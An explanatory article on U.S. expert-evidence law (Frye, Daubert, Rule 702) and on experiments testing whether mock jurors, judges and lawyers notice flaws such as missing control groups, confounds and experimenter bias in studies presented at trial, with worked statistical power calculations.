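# Whether jurors detect methodological flaws in scientific studies presented as evidence

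## What are jurors and judges asked to detect, and how is it tested?

Courts in the United States often hear from expert witnesses, whose training or experience lets them give opinions on matters outside most jurors' knowledge. Many of those opinions are based on scientific studies. A psychologist may describe an experiment on children's memory, or an epidemiologist may compare birth defects among the babies of women who did and did not take a drug. Someone in the courtroom has to notice if the study's design is flawed, because the expert's conclusion may then not follow from the data.

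Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people notice methodological flaws in studies presented as evidence. They write a simulated trial in which an expert describes a study, give some participants a sound version of the study and others a flawed version, and compare the two groups' judgments. Most participants are mock jurors, who read, hear or watch the trial and then give a verdict and ratings. Judges and lawyers have also taken part.

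Psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera ran many of these experiments with her colleagues. She recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that researchers before 1993 repeatedly tested whether psychological testimony changed verdicts and found that it did. In 1993, the Supreme Court ruled on when judges should admit scientific testimony, and Kovera turned to studying whether the testimony deserved its influence.

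### How the law screens expert evidence

For seventy years the leading test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to present the results of a systolic blood pressure test, a forerunner of the polygraph, as evidence of his innocence. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed. It required a technique to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" (quoted in LSU Law Center's *The Frye Rule*). As the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for federal judges, puts it, a judge applying *Frye* could in effect count heads among the relevant scientists.

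*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) ended that arrangement in the federal courts. Two children with serious birth defects and their parents sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier epidemiological data. The lower courts excluded the testimony because scientists did not generally accept those methods for establishing cause. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the trial judge must decide whether scientific testimony is relevant and reliable before the jury hears it, a duty lawyers call gatekeeping.

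The justices suggested that judges ask whether the theory or technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The Court later referred to these as four factors in *Kumho Tire Co. Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). The National Academies count five, because they list separately the standards and controls that govern a technique's use. Either list is flexible, and a judge may leave out factors that do not fit the case.

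None of the factors refers to a particular design flaw. A judge can look up whether a journal published a study and ask whether the field accepts its methods, but needs some understanding of how research works to assess testing and error rates. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, complained that the majority was turning trial judges into "amateur scientists".

Scientists call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The Court's justices knew the distinction but still called their own standard "reliability," though they said it would rest on scientific validity. Commentators have criticized this choice, according to an earlier edition of the judges' handbook, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011). Using "legal reliability" for the courts' standard of trustworthiness and "reliability"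 for consistency helps avoid confusion.

Two later cases clarified the standard. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), a man with lung cancer blamed PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, and the justices examined his experts' studies one at a time. The animal study involved infant mice that developed a different kind of cancer. Of four studies in people, two found no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and one found a link among people who had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Court saw an "analytical gap" between these data and the experts' opinion and upheld the exclusion of their testimony. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only when the trial judge had abused their discretion. Justice Stevens objected to judging the studies separately, since the experts had based their conclusion on all of them together.

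In *Kumho Tire*, a tire analyst blamed a fatal blowout on a defect after inspecting the tire by eye and by hand. The U.S. Supreme Court held that gatekeeping covers all expert testimony, including that of engineers and of witnesses who rely on experience. Judges may apply the *Daubert* factors to such testimony when they are a sensible measure of its legal reliability.

Rule 702 has since absorbed most of this. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a qualified expert may testify if the party offering the testimony shows the judge that, more likely than not:

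- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- (d) the opinion itself stays within what those principles and methods, reliably applied to the case at hand, can support.

Requirements (b) to (d) date, in substance, from 2000. An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule, because many courts had let jurors decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. The amendment also reworded part (d), as a handout from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces shows. The old text required that "the expert has reliably applied" the methods, while the new text concerns the resulting opinion. An expert who follows a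 sound procedure but claims more than it supports now fails the plain words of the rule. In *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026), who favor the amendment, count arguably ten federal appeals circuits that now apply it as the drafters intended.

In the note printed with the rule in the U.S. Code, the drafting committee gave as its reason that jurors may lack the specialized knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods, or to see when a conclusion goes further than the methods allow. The committee cited no research for this claim, which the experiments bear on directly. Under the same note, judges need not make a finding on legal reliability when nobody objects, so the opposing lawyer is often the first person who has to spot a flaw.

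### What happens when a flawed study gets through

The *Daubert* majority accepted that some weak testimony would reach jurors. It named three safeguards against "shaky but admissible" evidence: vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence, and careful instruction on the burden of proof. Some courts read this passage as permission to admit shaky testimony and let the jury evaluate it. The National Academies call that a mistake, since the safeguards are for testimony that the judge has already found admissible.

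Each safeguard depends on people doing something they may not be able to do. Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, explained that cross-examination requires the lawyer to recognize the flaw and write questions that expose it, and then requires jurors to learn enough from the exchange to judge the study differently. Contrary evidence usually comes from a second expert, and jurors have to work out which expert has the better argument. Instruction on the burden of proof seems different because the judge only tells jurors which side must prove its case and how sure they must be. Austin observed that this may change how much evidence jurors demand, but it teaches them nothing about research methods.

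### One study in four versions

Psychologists wrote the following study for a mock trial, and it shows what several common flaws look like in testimony.

A ten-year-old girl accuses her stepfather of sexual abuse. The police officer who interviewed her testifies for the prosecution and admits she had no special training in interviewing alleged victims of sexual abuse. A cognitive psychologist then testifies for the defense. He studies the suggestibility of memory, or how far questions containing false information can alter what a witness reports. In his latest experiment, a medical student gave 200 ten-year-olds a wellness exam, taking each child's pulse, blood pressure and temperature and checking the curve of the spine. The psychologist chose these tasks because, like abuse, they can involve undressing and physical contact with an adult. Afterwards, a research assistant posing as a nurse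 questioned the children about the exam. The psychologist has also read the transcript of the officer's interview with the girl and says it contains suggestive questions like those in his experiment.

The trial stays the same for every mock juror. Only the account of the experiment changes.

| Version | Questions | Details covered | Does the interviewer know the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Neutral for half the children, misleading for the other half | Central and peripheral details in both groups | No |
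| Missing control group | Misleading for all the children | Central and peripheral details | No |
| Confound | Neutral for half, misleading for the other half | Central details only in the neutral group, peripheral details only in the misleading group | No |
| Experimenter bias | Neutral for half, misleading for the other half | Central and peripheral details in both groups | Yes |

Central details are those such as what the medical student did, while peripheral details include how the exam room looked. All four versions concern internal validity, the degree to which a study's design supports the conclusion that a supposed cause produced an effect, in this case that misleading questions led to mistaken answers.

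Suppose, using invented figures, that in the sound version children who heard misleading questions got 40 percent of their answers wrong, compared with 15 percent for children who heard neutral questions. Both groups had the same exam, answered the same number of questions about the same kinds of detail, and spoke to an interviewer who knew only that she was to ask the questions, so the wording of the questions is the obvious explanation for the 25-point gap.

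Without the neutral questions, only the 40 percent figure would remain. Ten-year-olds might get 40 percent of such answers wrong however an adult asks, but a juror may well take the figure as proof that suggestion distorts memory because it sounds high. This flaw is called a missing control group. Nobody can isolate the effect of a supposed cause without a comparison group that isn't exposed to it.

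The version with a confound has two groups and can produce the same figures as the sound version, 40 percent against 15. But the groups differ in two ways, because one heard neutral questions about what the medical student did and the other heard misleading questions about things like the room. Children may remember a room less well than what someone did to them, and this second difference, called a confound, could explain the result equally well. The study in *Joiner* of people exposed to several carcinogens had the same weakness, since any of the other substances might have caused the cancers.

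With experimenter bias, the groups and questions stay the same, but the assistant knows the purpose of the study and the result her employer expects. Without meaning to, she might press a little harder when she reads out a misleading question, or accept a wrong answer more readily. Researchers also call this flaw nonblind testing, and they usually prevent it by keeping the interviewer "blind" to the prediction. An interviewer who knows the prediction may or may not have affected the answers, so a careful reader would trust the result less but need not reject it. A missing control group is more serious because the study then gives its conclusion no support at all.

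### Flaws in the measure itself

A study can compare the right groups in the right way and still go wrong because its measure is poor. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. For example, an intelligence test that consisted mostly of questions about classical music would have low construct validity, because it would reward children whose parents play that music at home.

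Reliability, in the scientific sense, is the consistency of a measure. Austin wrote a mock case around an expert's intelligence test and varied three common indices of the test's reliability. Test-retest reliability is high if a child who takes the test twice gets about the same score. Inter-observer reliability is high if two examiners who score the same performance agree. Internal consistency is high if children who do well on some of the test's items tend to do well on the rest. One group of participants learned that all three indices were high, and another group learned that they were only moderate.

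A test can be reliable without being valid. Two measurements of the circumference of a child's head will agree closely, but neither measures intelligence. Unreliability matters in court because a court may rely heavily on one person's score. If a child scores 112 on an intelligence test one month and 94 the next, with nothing changed in between, neither score is a good basis for saying that an accident lowered the child's intelligence.

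Reliability problems also differ from the flaws in the suggestibility study because they are usually presented to jurors as numbers, and a juror has to know what counts as a good number. A juror who hears that interviewers knew the prediction can at least imagine what might go wrong, but a coefficient of 0.6 means little to someone who has never seen one.

### The standard experiment

The experiment with the girl and her stepfather has the same basic design as most of this research. The researchers recruited 223 adults in southern California who were eligible for jury service. Each read a 16-page summary of the trial, with opening statements, testimony, cross-examination, closing arguments and California's standard jury instructions. The four accounts of the expert's study each came in two forms. The expert said either that a prestigious peer-reviewed journal had published his findings or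 that he had only just finished the work and no one had reviewed it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of the eight resulting versions of the trial.

With enough participants, random assignment should make the people who read about the flawed study similar to those who read about the sound one in education, sympathies and patience. If the two groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the flaw is the likely reason. Researchers include the detail about publication to test whether people rely on a heuristic cue, a surface feature used as a shortcut for judging quality, when they cannot judge the methods themselves.

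After reading, participants gave a verdict and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 7. They also used a 1-to-7 scale to rate whether the expert's research was valid, was reliable, followed good scientific principles and used appropriate measures of suggestibility. The researchers averaged these four ratings into a single score for the quality of the evidence. Participants also answered questions about the child's credibility and the police interview. The evidence about both was the same in every version, so different answers between versions would suggest that doubts about the study had affected how participants judged other evidence.

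Four more questions were manipulation checks, which test whether participants noticed the fact that differed between versions. One asked whether the children in the study had heard only suggestive questions or both kinds. Another asked whether the research assistant knew what the study was supposed to find. Without such checks, participants might have given a sound and a flawed study identical ratings because they skimmed the passage. If they report the fact correctly and still rate the two studies alike, as most did for some of the flaws here, inattention probably isn't the reason.

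A flaw may well affect jurors' ratings of a study's quality without affecting their verdict, because a verdict has only two values and depends on the whole trial. A mock juror could dismiss the suggestibility study entirely and still acquit the stepfather because the girl's account seemed uncertain. The direction of the expected effect on verdicts also depends on which side called the expert. Here he testifies for the defense, so jurors who notice the flaw should be more likely to convict. In a civil case, jurors who notice a flaw in a study presented by the plaintiff's expert should be more likely to favor the defendant.

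A finding of "no difference" also needs careful interpretation, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. The researchers calculated that 223 participants gave them an 88 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they could have missed smaller ones. The experiment also differed from a real trial because participants worked alone, could reread the testimony at their own pace, never deliberated, and made decisions that had no legal consequences.

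Judges in these studies read a short account of the case and say whether they would admit the expert's testimony. Lawyers say whether they would ask the judge to exclude it and what they would ask the expert in cross-examination. To test a safeguard, researchers include it in only some versions of the trial. Austin, for example, gave some mock jurors a scientifically informed cross-examination, which exposes the methods of the expert's study, and gave others one that did not address the methods.

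### Sensitivity and skepticism

A safeguard can lower people's opinion of a flawed study without helping them recognize the flaw. Three sets of invented ratings illustrate this. Each rating is an average score for evidence quality on a 7-point scale, where 7 is best.

| Pattern | Sound study | Flawed study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
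| Skeptical of both | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

In the first row, the flaw does not affect people's ratings. The second row shows sensitivity, meaning that people rate the flawed study lower because of its flaw and leave their rating of the sound study unchanged. The third row shows a skepticism effect, in which people rate both studies lower but distinguish between them no better than before. Ratings of 4.0 and 4.0 count as skepticism only because they are lower than the 5.0 and 5.0 given by people who had no safeguard. Without that comparison, the ratings could come from a group that considers all psychology mediocre.

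An experiment on a safeguard needs at least four groups: a sound study with and without the safeguard, and a flawed study with and without it. If researchers used only the flawed study and found that an opposing expert lowered its rating from 5.0 to 4.0, they couldn't tell whether jurors had noticed the flaw or had become more skeptical of expert testimony in general. According to a grant abstract listed on Grantome, earlier work on opposing experts had found that jurors grew skeptical of all expert testimony and no more sensitive to its flaws.

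Sensitivity and skepticism can also occur together. Austin recounts a 1990 experiment in which expert testimony about eyewitness memory made mock jurors more sensitive to the conditions that affect an identification and also more doubtful of the identification in general. On the scale above, ratings of 4.5 for the sound study and 3.0 for the flawed one would show both effects. The half-point drop for the sound study would disadvantage the party whose expert did the research properly.

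## Do mock jurors notice when a study is flawed?

Mock jurors notice some flaws. Most of the evidence comes from three experiments published between 2008 and 2010. In the two later ones, participants rated an expert's study as weaker when it had no control group, but they did not clearly rate it lower for a confound or for experimenter bias, and their verdicts did not change. In the 2008 experiment, only some jurors reacted to a missing control group. Psychologists often summarize these results by saying that jurors can spot a simple flaw but miss subtler ones. The evidence that jurors can spot a simple flaw is fairly good, but the evidence that they miss subtler ones is weaker because the experiments were too small to distinguish a modest reaction from none.

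### Two experiments with a harassment case

In *Juror Need for Cognition and Sensitivity to Methodological Flaws in Expert Evidence* (2008), psychologist Bradley McAuliff and Kovera tested citizens who had reported for jury duty. The mock trial was a civil case about a hostile work environment, meaning harassment serious enough to make a workplace abusive. The plaintiff's expert described a study that either had or lacked a control group, and said that it either had or had not been published in a journal.

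The researchers also measured each juror's need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, and split the jurors at the median score. When the study had a control group, jurors in the upper half rated it higher and were more likely to find for the plaintiff, whose expert had presented it. The control group made no reliable difference to jurors in the lower half.

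This is the only one of the three experiments in which a flaw affected verdicts. The result indicates that people who like to think hard are more likely to react to a missing control group, but not how many such people sit on juries. A median split always puts half the sample in the "high" group, whatever their scores, so a person who counts as high in one sample might count as low in another.

*Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, 2009) kept the harassment case and added two more flaws. Its participants were 248 community members eligible for jury service. The plaintiff's expert had studied whether sexualized advertisements affect how men behave toward women. In the sound version, he randomly assigned men to see either sexualized or ordinary advertisements. A female assistant then interviewed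 each man without knowing which kind he had seen.

The researchers built in each flaw with a small change:

- For the missing control group, all the men saw sexualized advertisements.
- For experimenter bias, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen.
- For the confound, one woman interviewed only the men who had seen sexualized advertisements, and a different woman interviewed only the others. If the two groups of men behaved differently, the advertisements might be the reason, but so might the women.

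Jurors rated the evidence and the expert's credibility higher when the study was sound than when it had no control group. Neither the confound nor experimenter bias made a statistically significant difference. Verdicts were similar in all four groups.

### The child abuse case

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) used the trial of the stepfather, with its experiment on 200 children and a wellness exam, in *I Spy with My Little Eye*. They wanted to know whether the 2009 pattern would hold in a different kind of trial. The new case was criminal instead of civil, the expert testified for the defense instead of the plaintiff, and the study concerned children's memory. They recruited 223 participants through flyers and through students who referred members of their extended families, and paid each $10.

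| Version of the study | Quality of the evidence (1 to 7) | Defendant's guilt (1 to 7) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.85 | 4.92 | 65% |
| Missing control group | 3.77 | 5.51 | 73% |
| Confound | 4.28 | 5.04 | 55% |
| Experimenter bias | 4.32 | 5.27 | 67% |

The only statistically significant difference in the quality ratings was the 1.08-point gap between the sound version and the version with no control group. Differences between the versions accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in these ratings, which McAuliff and Duckworth describe as a small effect. Guilt ratings and verdicts did not differ significantly between versions.

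The flaws also made no significant difference to how jurors rated the other evidence. Average ratings stayed between 4.56 and 4.93 for the girl's credibility and between 4.12 and 4.62 for the police interview. The lower quality ratings when the control group was missing therefore seem to reflect sensitivity to that study rather than general doubt.

Whether the study had been published had no significant effect on the quality ratings. McAuliff and Duckworth had expected jurors to use publication as a shortcut for judging the study when they could not see the confound or the experimenter bias. However, among jurors who read the version with no control group, the average guilt rating was 6.13 when the study had been published in a journal and 4.81 when it had not. Publication therefore seemed to hurt the defendant, even though the defense had called the expert. About 28 people read each of those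 two versions, and the effect appeared on only one of the measures, so McAuliff and Duckworth doubted that it was robust.

The reaction to the missing control group is easier to trust because it appeared in two quite different trials. Jurors in the child abuse case might have given lower ratings to a study that asked every child misleading questions because it seemed unfair to the children, without thinking about cause and effect. But the harassment study had no such feature, and jurors still thought less of it when no men saw ordinary advertisements.

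It also fits what Americans know about research. In *Juries Judging Science*, legal scholar Valerie Hans (2025) cites a National Science Foundation report in which 60 percent of adults could identify the value of a control group, but only 50 percent could recognize a scientific hypothesis. If about six in ten jurors know why a comparison group matters, the average rating of a study without one should fall, even if the other four in ten see nothing wrong.

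Two earlier results fit less well. In the 2008 harassment experiment, only jurors high in need for cognition reacted. McAuliff and Duckworth did not measure need for cognition, so they could not check whether their participants simply scored higher. Lora Levett and Kovera used a very similar child abuse trial in 2008 and found that jurors reacted only when an opposing expert had criticized the study's methods.

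Perhaps because of these results, later summaries sometimes list missing control groups among the flaws that jurors overlook, but the experiments of 2009 and 2010 contradict that. A 2019 article in the journal *Law and Human Behavior*, quoted in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, correctly reports that mock jurors were sensitive to missing control groups but did not recognize confounds or nonblind testing. *Expert Evidence*, from Margaret Kovera's laboratory, likewise lists only confounds and experimenter bias as flaws that jurors fail to identify without help.

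### What the jurors had taken in

The manipulation checks in McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment offered participants two possible answers about the fact that made each study flawed.

| Version | The fact | Readers who reported it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Missing control group | The children heard only suggestive questions | 93% |
| Confound | Only children who heard suggestive questions answered questions about peripheral details | 86% |
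| Experimenter bias | The research assistant knew the purpose and the predicted findings | 90% |

Most jurors, then, could say what happened in the study. McAuliff and Duckworth also repeated their main analyses using only the participants who answered these questions correctly and found the same pattern, so inattention does not explain why the confound and experimenter bias had so little effect.

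A juror who knows the fact still has to infer the flaw from it. To spot the confound, the juror has to suppose that children might remember a room less well than a physical exam, and then see that this difference alone could produce the extra wrong answers. Nobody explains either step in the testimony.

To notice experimenter bias, a juror has to imagine how even an honest assistant might influence the children's answers. Noticing a missing control group only requires asking how the children would have done with ordinary questions, which may come more naturally because people often make similar comparisons about prices and diets.

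The percentages overstate how many jurors knew the answers, because someone guessing between two answers will be right half the time. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, 86 percent correct would mean that about 72 percent knew it, since half of the remaining 28 percent would guess right. The same correction lowers 93 percent to 86 and 90 percent to 80, so all three figures are still large majorities.

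The percentages come only from people who read the flawed version in question, so someone who assumes that research assistants always know what a study is for would have answered "yes, she knew" and counted as attentive. The questions also drew participants' attention to the crucial fact, and participants could look back at the trial summary while they answered. A juror might recognize the right answer without having had it in mind when rating the study a few minutes earlier.

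So the checks show that most jurors knew the relevant fact about the study. The natural reading is that they failed to infer from it that the study was flawed, but the ratings are also compatible with some jurors recognizing the flaw and giving it little weight.

### One flaw and not the others?

Jurors gave the study with a confound an average quality rating of 4.28 and the study with experimenter bias 4.32. Both ratings are almost exactly halfway between the 4.85 for the sound study and the 3.77 for the study with no control group. McAuliff and Duckworth found that neither differed significantly from the rating for the sound study, but neither differed significantly from the rating for the study with no control group either. The first result is the basis for saying that jurors missed these flaws. By the same reasoning, the second would mean that jurors treated a confounded study like one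 with no control group, a flaw they plainly did react to.

The two statements can't both be right, and the data don't show which is closer to the truth. To show that jurors detect a missing control group better than a confound, researchers would need to find that the missing control group lowers ratings more. In 2010 it lowered them by 1.08 points and the confound lowered them by 0.57, but that difference could be due to chance.

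The two smaller drops were close to statistically significant. Four versions make six possible pairs, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that a large gap will appear by chance. McAuliff and Duckworth guarded against this with Tukey's test, which requires larger gaps when there are more groups to compare. Based on their published standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings were spread, the required gap was about 0.65 points. The drop was 0.57 points for the confound and 0.53 for experimenter bias. In an experiment with only two versions, one sound and one flawed, either drop would have been significant at the usual 5 percent level with the same number of people.

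McAuliff and Duckworth were right to use the stricter test. They also gave two reasons for thinking their experiment was large enough. It had an 88 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (its statistical power), and the same ratings had picked up the missing control group, so the measure evidently worked.

Neither reason rules out a modest reaction to the other flaws. With 223 people, the standard formula gives a power of .88 for the overall test of whether the four versions differ *anywhere*, but the chance of detecting a gap between two particular versions is lower. By convention, a medium-sized gap is half a standard deviation, or about 0.65 points on this scale, which is also the gap that Tukey's test required. If the true gap were exactly that large, random variation would put the observed gap below that threshold about half the time, so the researchers had roughly an even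 chance of detecting it. The result for the missing control group shows that the ratings could register a drop of a whole point, but not that 56 people per version were enough to register half a point.

The 2009 experiment strengthens the case somewhat, because McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez got the same pattern of significant and nonsignificant results with a different trial and about 62 people per version. But if a confound really does lower ratings by as much as it seemed to in 2010, two experiments of this size would both miss it more than a quarter of the time.

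Jurors may also have split in a way the averages don't show. Ratings of the sound study had a standard deviation of 1.03, compared with 1.23 to 1.43 for the flawed versions. The wider spread could arise if some readers marked a flawed study down sharply and the rest didn't mark it down at all. The numbers would fit a little over half of readers taking off two points each for the missing control group, and about a quarter taking off slightly more than two for the confound. Other patterns would fit too, but if this one is right, a typical jury of twelve would include about three people who saw something wrong with the confounded study.

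It is also unclear how far the ratings *should* have fallen, because neither experiment had a benchmark, such as ratings of the same four versions by experienced researchers. Experimenter bias is less serious than a missing control group, so the half-point drop for it might be about right. A drop that small is harder to justify for the confound, which leaves the cause of the errors open. A careful reader would probably rate the confounded study nearly as low as the study with no control group, but jurors in the 2010 experiment rated it half a point higher on average.

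Flick, Smith and Schweitzer (2022), in *Influence of expert degree and scientific validity of testimony*, gave 273 people another hostile work environment case. They varied whether the expert had a master's degree or a PhD, and whether the study was high or low in internal validity and in ecological validity, meaning how closely its setting resembled real life. When the testimony was of high quality, participants thought better of the expert and the evidence if the expert had a PhD rather than a master's. The effect of the degree depended on the quality of the science, which suggests that participants were at least somewhat sensitive to quality. But this result combines the two kinds of validity, so it can't show whether people reacted to a flaw in the study's design.

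### Why a verdict is a blunt measure

The unchanged verdicts are weak evidence that flawed science makes no difference to the outcome of a trial, because the experiments were unlikely to detect a difference. With only two possible verdicts, a juror whose belief in the defendant's guilt rises from 5 to 6 on a 7-point scale votes "guilty" both times.

Suppose that a flaw in a prosecution expert's study really does lower convictions from 60 percent to 50 percent. For a defendant this is a large difference, since one person in ten would go free instead of being convicted. The usual formula gives the number of people that researchers need in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it:

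n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent. The middle bracket measures how much verdicts vary from person to person. The last term is the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

An experiment with four versions would therefore need about 1,540 participants. McAuliff and Duckworth had 223, or about 56 per version. With groups of that size, the chance of detecting a fall in convictions from 60 to 50 percent is about one in five. The chance would reach 80 percent only if the flaw cut convictions from 60 percent to about 34 percent. Rating scales need far fewer participants. With about 63 people in each of two groups, an experiment has the same 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation.

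In the 2010 verdicts, the conviction rate was 8 percentage points higher when the study had no control group than when it was sound, which is the direction we would expect if jurors saw the flaw. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points lower to 25 points higher, a range that includes both no effect and a large one.

The missing control group also seems to have affected mock jurors' ratings of the study most, their ratings of guilt less, and their verdicts least. It lowered quality ratings by almost 0.9 standard deviations. Guilt ratings moved in the expected direction by about a third of a standard deviation and verdicts by less, but neither change was significant. Some decline in the effect is to be expected, because a verdict depends on the whole trial.

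Another gap in the design is that all eight versions of the trial included the expert, so nobody knows how jurors would have voted without him. If even the sound study had little influence on verdicts, a flaw would have changed verdicts little, even if jurors noticed it. A version with no expert would show whether verdicts stayed the same because jurors missed the flaw or because the study mattered little to them.

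Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, measured guilt with ratings, which can capture smaller differences than verdicts, and still found no effect of methodological cues on judgments of guilt. They asked people to imagine being jurors in a series of short fictional cases. In one, a man is on trial for dealing drugs, and his lawyer argues that suggestive police questions may have distorted the testimony of the man's 16-year-old son. Each case came with a summary of a memory study that favored the defense. Participants rated their confidence in the study and the suspect's guilt on 100-point scales. Everyone judged several versions, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings with one another, which makes small effects easier to find.

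Laypeople noticed sample size. In one group of 89, average confidence rose from 53 when a study had about 10 participants to 68 when it had about 1,000. In another group of 91, it rose from 54 to 65. But their guilt ratings stayed the same. In a statistical comparison, the guilt ratings fit "no effect" better than "some effect" by about 9 to 1 in one group and 12 to 1 in the other.

Two less familiar signs of quality did not affect laypeople's confidence. It averaged 60 whether or not the researchers had preregistered the study, which means publicly recording their plans in advance. It also made no difference whether the summary described a first study, a replication or a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. All the participants had read a glossary of these terms and passed a comprehension test, but, as in the child abuse experiment, they did not use what they knew.

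The unchanged guilt ratings count against the idea that verdicts don't change only because they are a crude measure, but they aren't decisive. Average guilt was close to 50 in both lay groups, and people who had more confidence in the research were barely less inclined to think the suspect guilty. The studies may have had almost no influence on guilt, whatever their quality. Wiechert and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about verdicts under trial conditions from their guilt measure. Sample size also differs from the flaws in the earlier experiments, such as a missing control group, which testing more children wouldn't fix.

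### How much does a juror need to understand?

Hans is more optimistic about juries, and her reasons come mostly from real trials. She argues that jurors need to understand an expert's testimony well enough to apply it to the facts of the case, but not as well as another expert would. She cites a trade secrets trial, described by the legal sociologist Richard Lempert, in which complex chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. Lempert thought all but one of them favored a sensible verdict anyway, because a fair decision did not seem to require a scientist's grasp of the evidence.

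The trade secrets trial was one of thirteen long or difficult trials that Lempert reviewed, all of which scholars or journalists had already studied closely. He rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible and two as low. Hans adds that judges and juries usually agree. In a 1966 study, judges said how they would have decided cases that juries had just heard, and they agreed with the jury in 78 percent of both criminal and civil trials. Later researchers found that disagreement was about as common in simple trials as in complex ones. If jurors often failed to understand technical evidence, one would expect more disagreement in the complex trials.

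Real jurors also seem interested in the substance of expert testimony. Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues studied fifty civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may submit questions for witnesses. Jurors in those trials submitted 257 questions for experts. Only 5.8 percent were about the expert's credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions.

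Hans's argument is a good answer to anyone who says that juries cannot handle scientific cases. It only partly answers the experiments, because in some cases jurors have to understand the flaw in order to apply the evidence. The stepfather's jurors could ignore how the medical student measured the curve of a child's spine, but they could not sensibly use the study without knowing whether misleading questions had caused the children's mistakes. The study cannot answer that question without a control group, and with the confound its answer is ambiguous. Seeing this takes no advanced training, but it is part of understanding "enough" in Hans's sense.

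The evidence from real trials is also not detailed enough to show whether jurors caught a particular flaw. Lempert judged whole verdicts, and a jury can reach a defensible verdict while giving one bad study too much weight. Agreement with the judge is reassuring only if the judge would have noticed the flaw, and Hans says judges may have no more scientific expertise than jurors. The Arizona questions show that jurors think about causation, but not whether they recognize a study design that cannot establish it.

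One of Lempert's cases shows how a gap in the evidence can mislead a jury. Several people with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued over their exposure to asbestos, and their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time. The jury awarded damages as if all of them would become as ill as the sickest plaintiff. The disease varies from person to person, but the defense called no witness to say so. Hans blames trial strategy rather than the jury, which is fair. The experiments would also lead one to expect this kind of award when jurors hear an incomplete scientific claim and nobody in the courtroom points out what is missing.

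Misjudging a study, then, matters more when a case relies heavily on the science. Where a study is one item among many, as in the stepfather's trial, jurors can misjudge it and still reach a reasonable verdict on the rest of the evidence. They have less other evidence to rely on when studies are the main evidence of cause. In the lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup, for example, jurors had to decide whether it had caused the plaintiffs' cancers after hearing experts discuss experiments on rodents, comparisons of people with and without the disease, and meta-analyses, some of them sponsored by the manufacturer. Hans acknowledges that following this testimony took some basic understanding of how scientists do research.

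## Do judges, lawyers and scientists do better?

Judges and lawyers usually get to assess a study before a jury hears about it. In experiments, both groups have treated flawed studies much like sound ones, despite having more education than the average juror and far more practice with expert witnesses. Scientists are trained in research methods and can find flaws when asked to look. But they often miss major errors when reviewing papers for journals, and they are more forgiving of a flawed study when its topic is important.

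### Florida judges and the harassment study

Kovera and McAuliff tested Florida state judges in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000). The judges read about a workplace harassment suit much like the one in the 2009 jury experiment. A social psychologist planned to testify about her own study of men's behavior toward women. In different versions, the study was either sound or had one of the same three flaws, and it either had or had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Each judge decided whether to admit the testimony, gave reasons and rated its quality.

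Only 17 percent of the judges would have admitted the testimony. Neither the study's design nor its publication affected their decisions. Most judges, then, would have excluded the plaintiff's evidence even when the study was sound.

The low admission rate also makes these decisions a weak test of whether judges noticed the flaws. If about 17 percent of judges admit a sound study, a flaw can lower that rate by at most 17 points, even if every judge excludes the flawed version. A smaller effect would be very hard to detect.

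According to Austin, only 8 percent of judges identified the missing control group when they explained a decision to exclude testimony, while 13 percent mentioned the confound and 9 percent experimenter bias. These figures probably understate how many judges noticed a flaw, because a judge who considers testimony irrelevant needs no further reason to exclude it. Naming a flaw unprompted is also harder than giving a study a lower rating, which is all the jurors had to do.

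Still, nothing in the results suggests that judges did better than jurors. Austin describes the judges as generally insensitive to whether the study had a control group, and the lack of one was the only flaw that jurors clearly marked down in 2009 and 2010.

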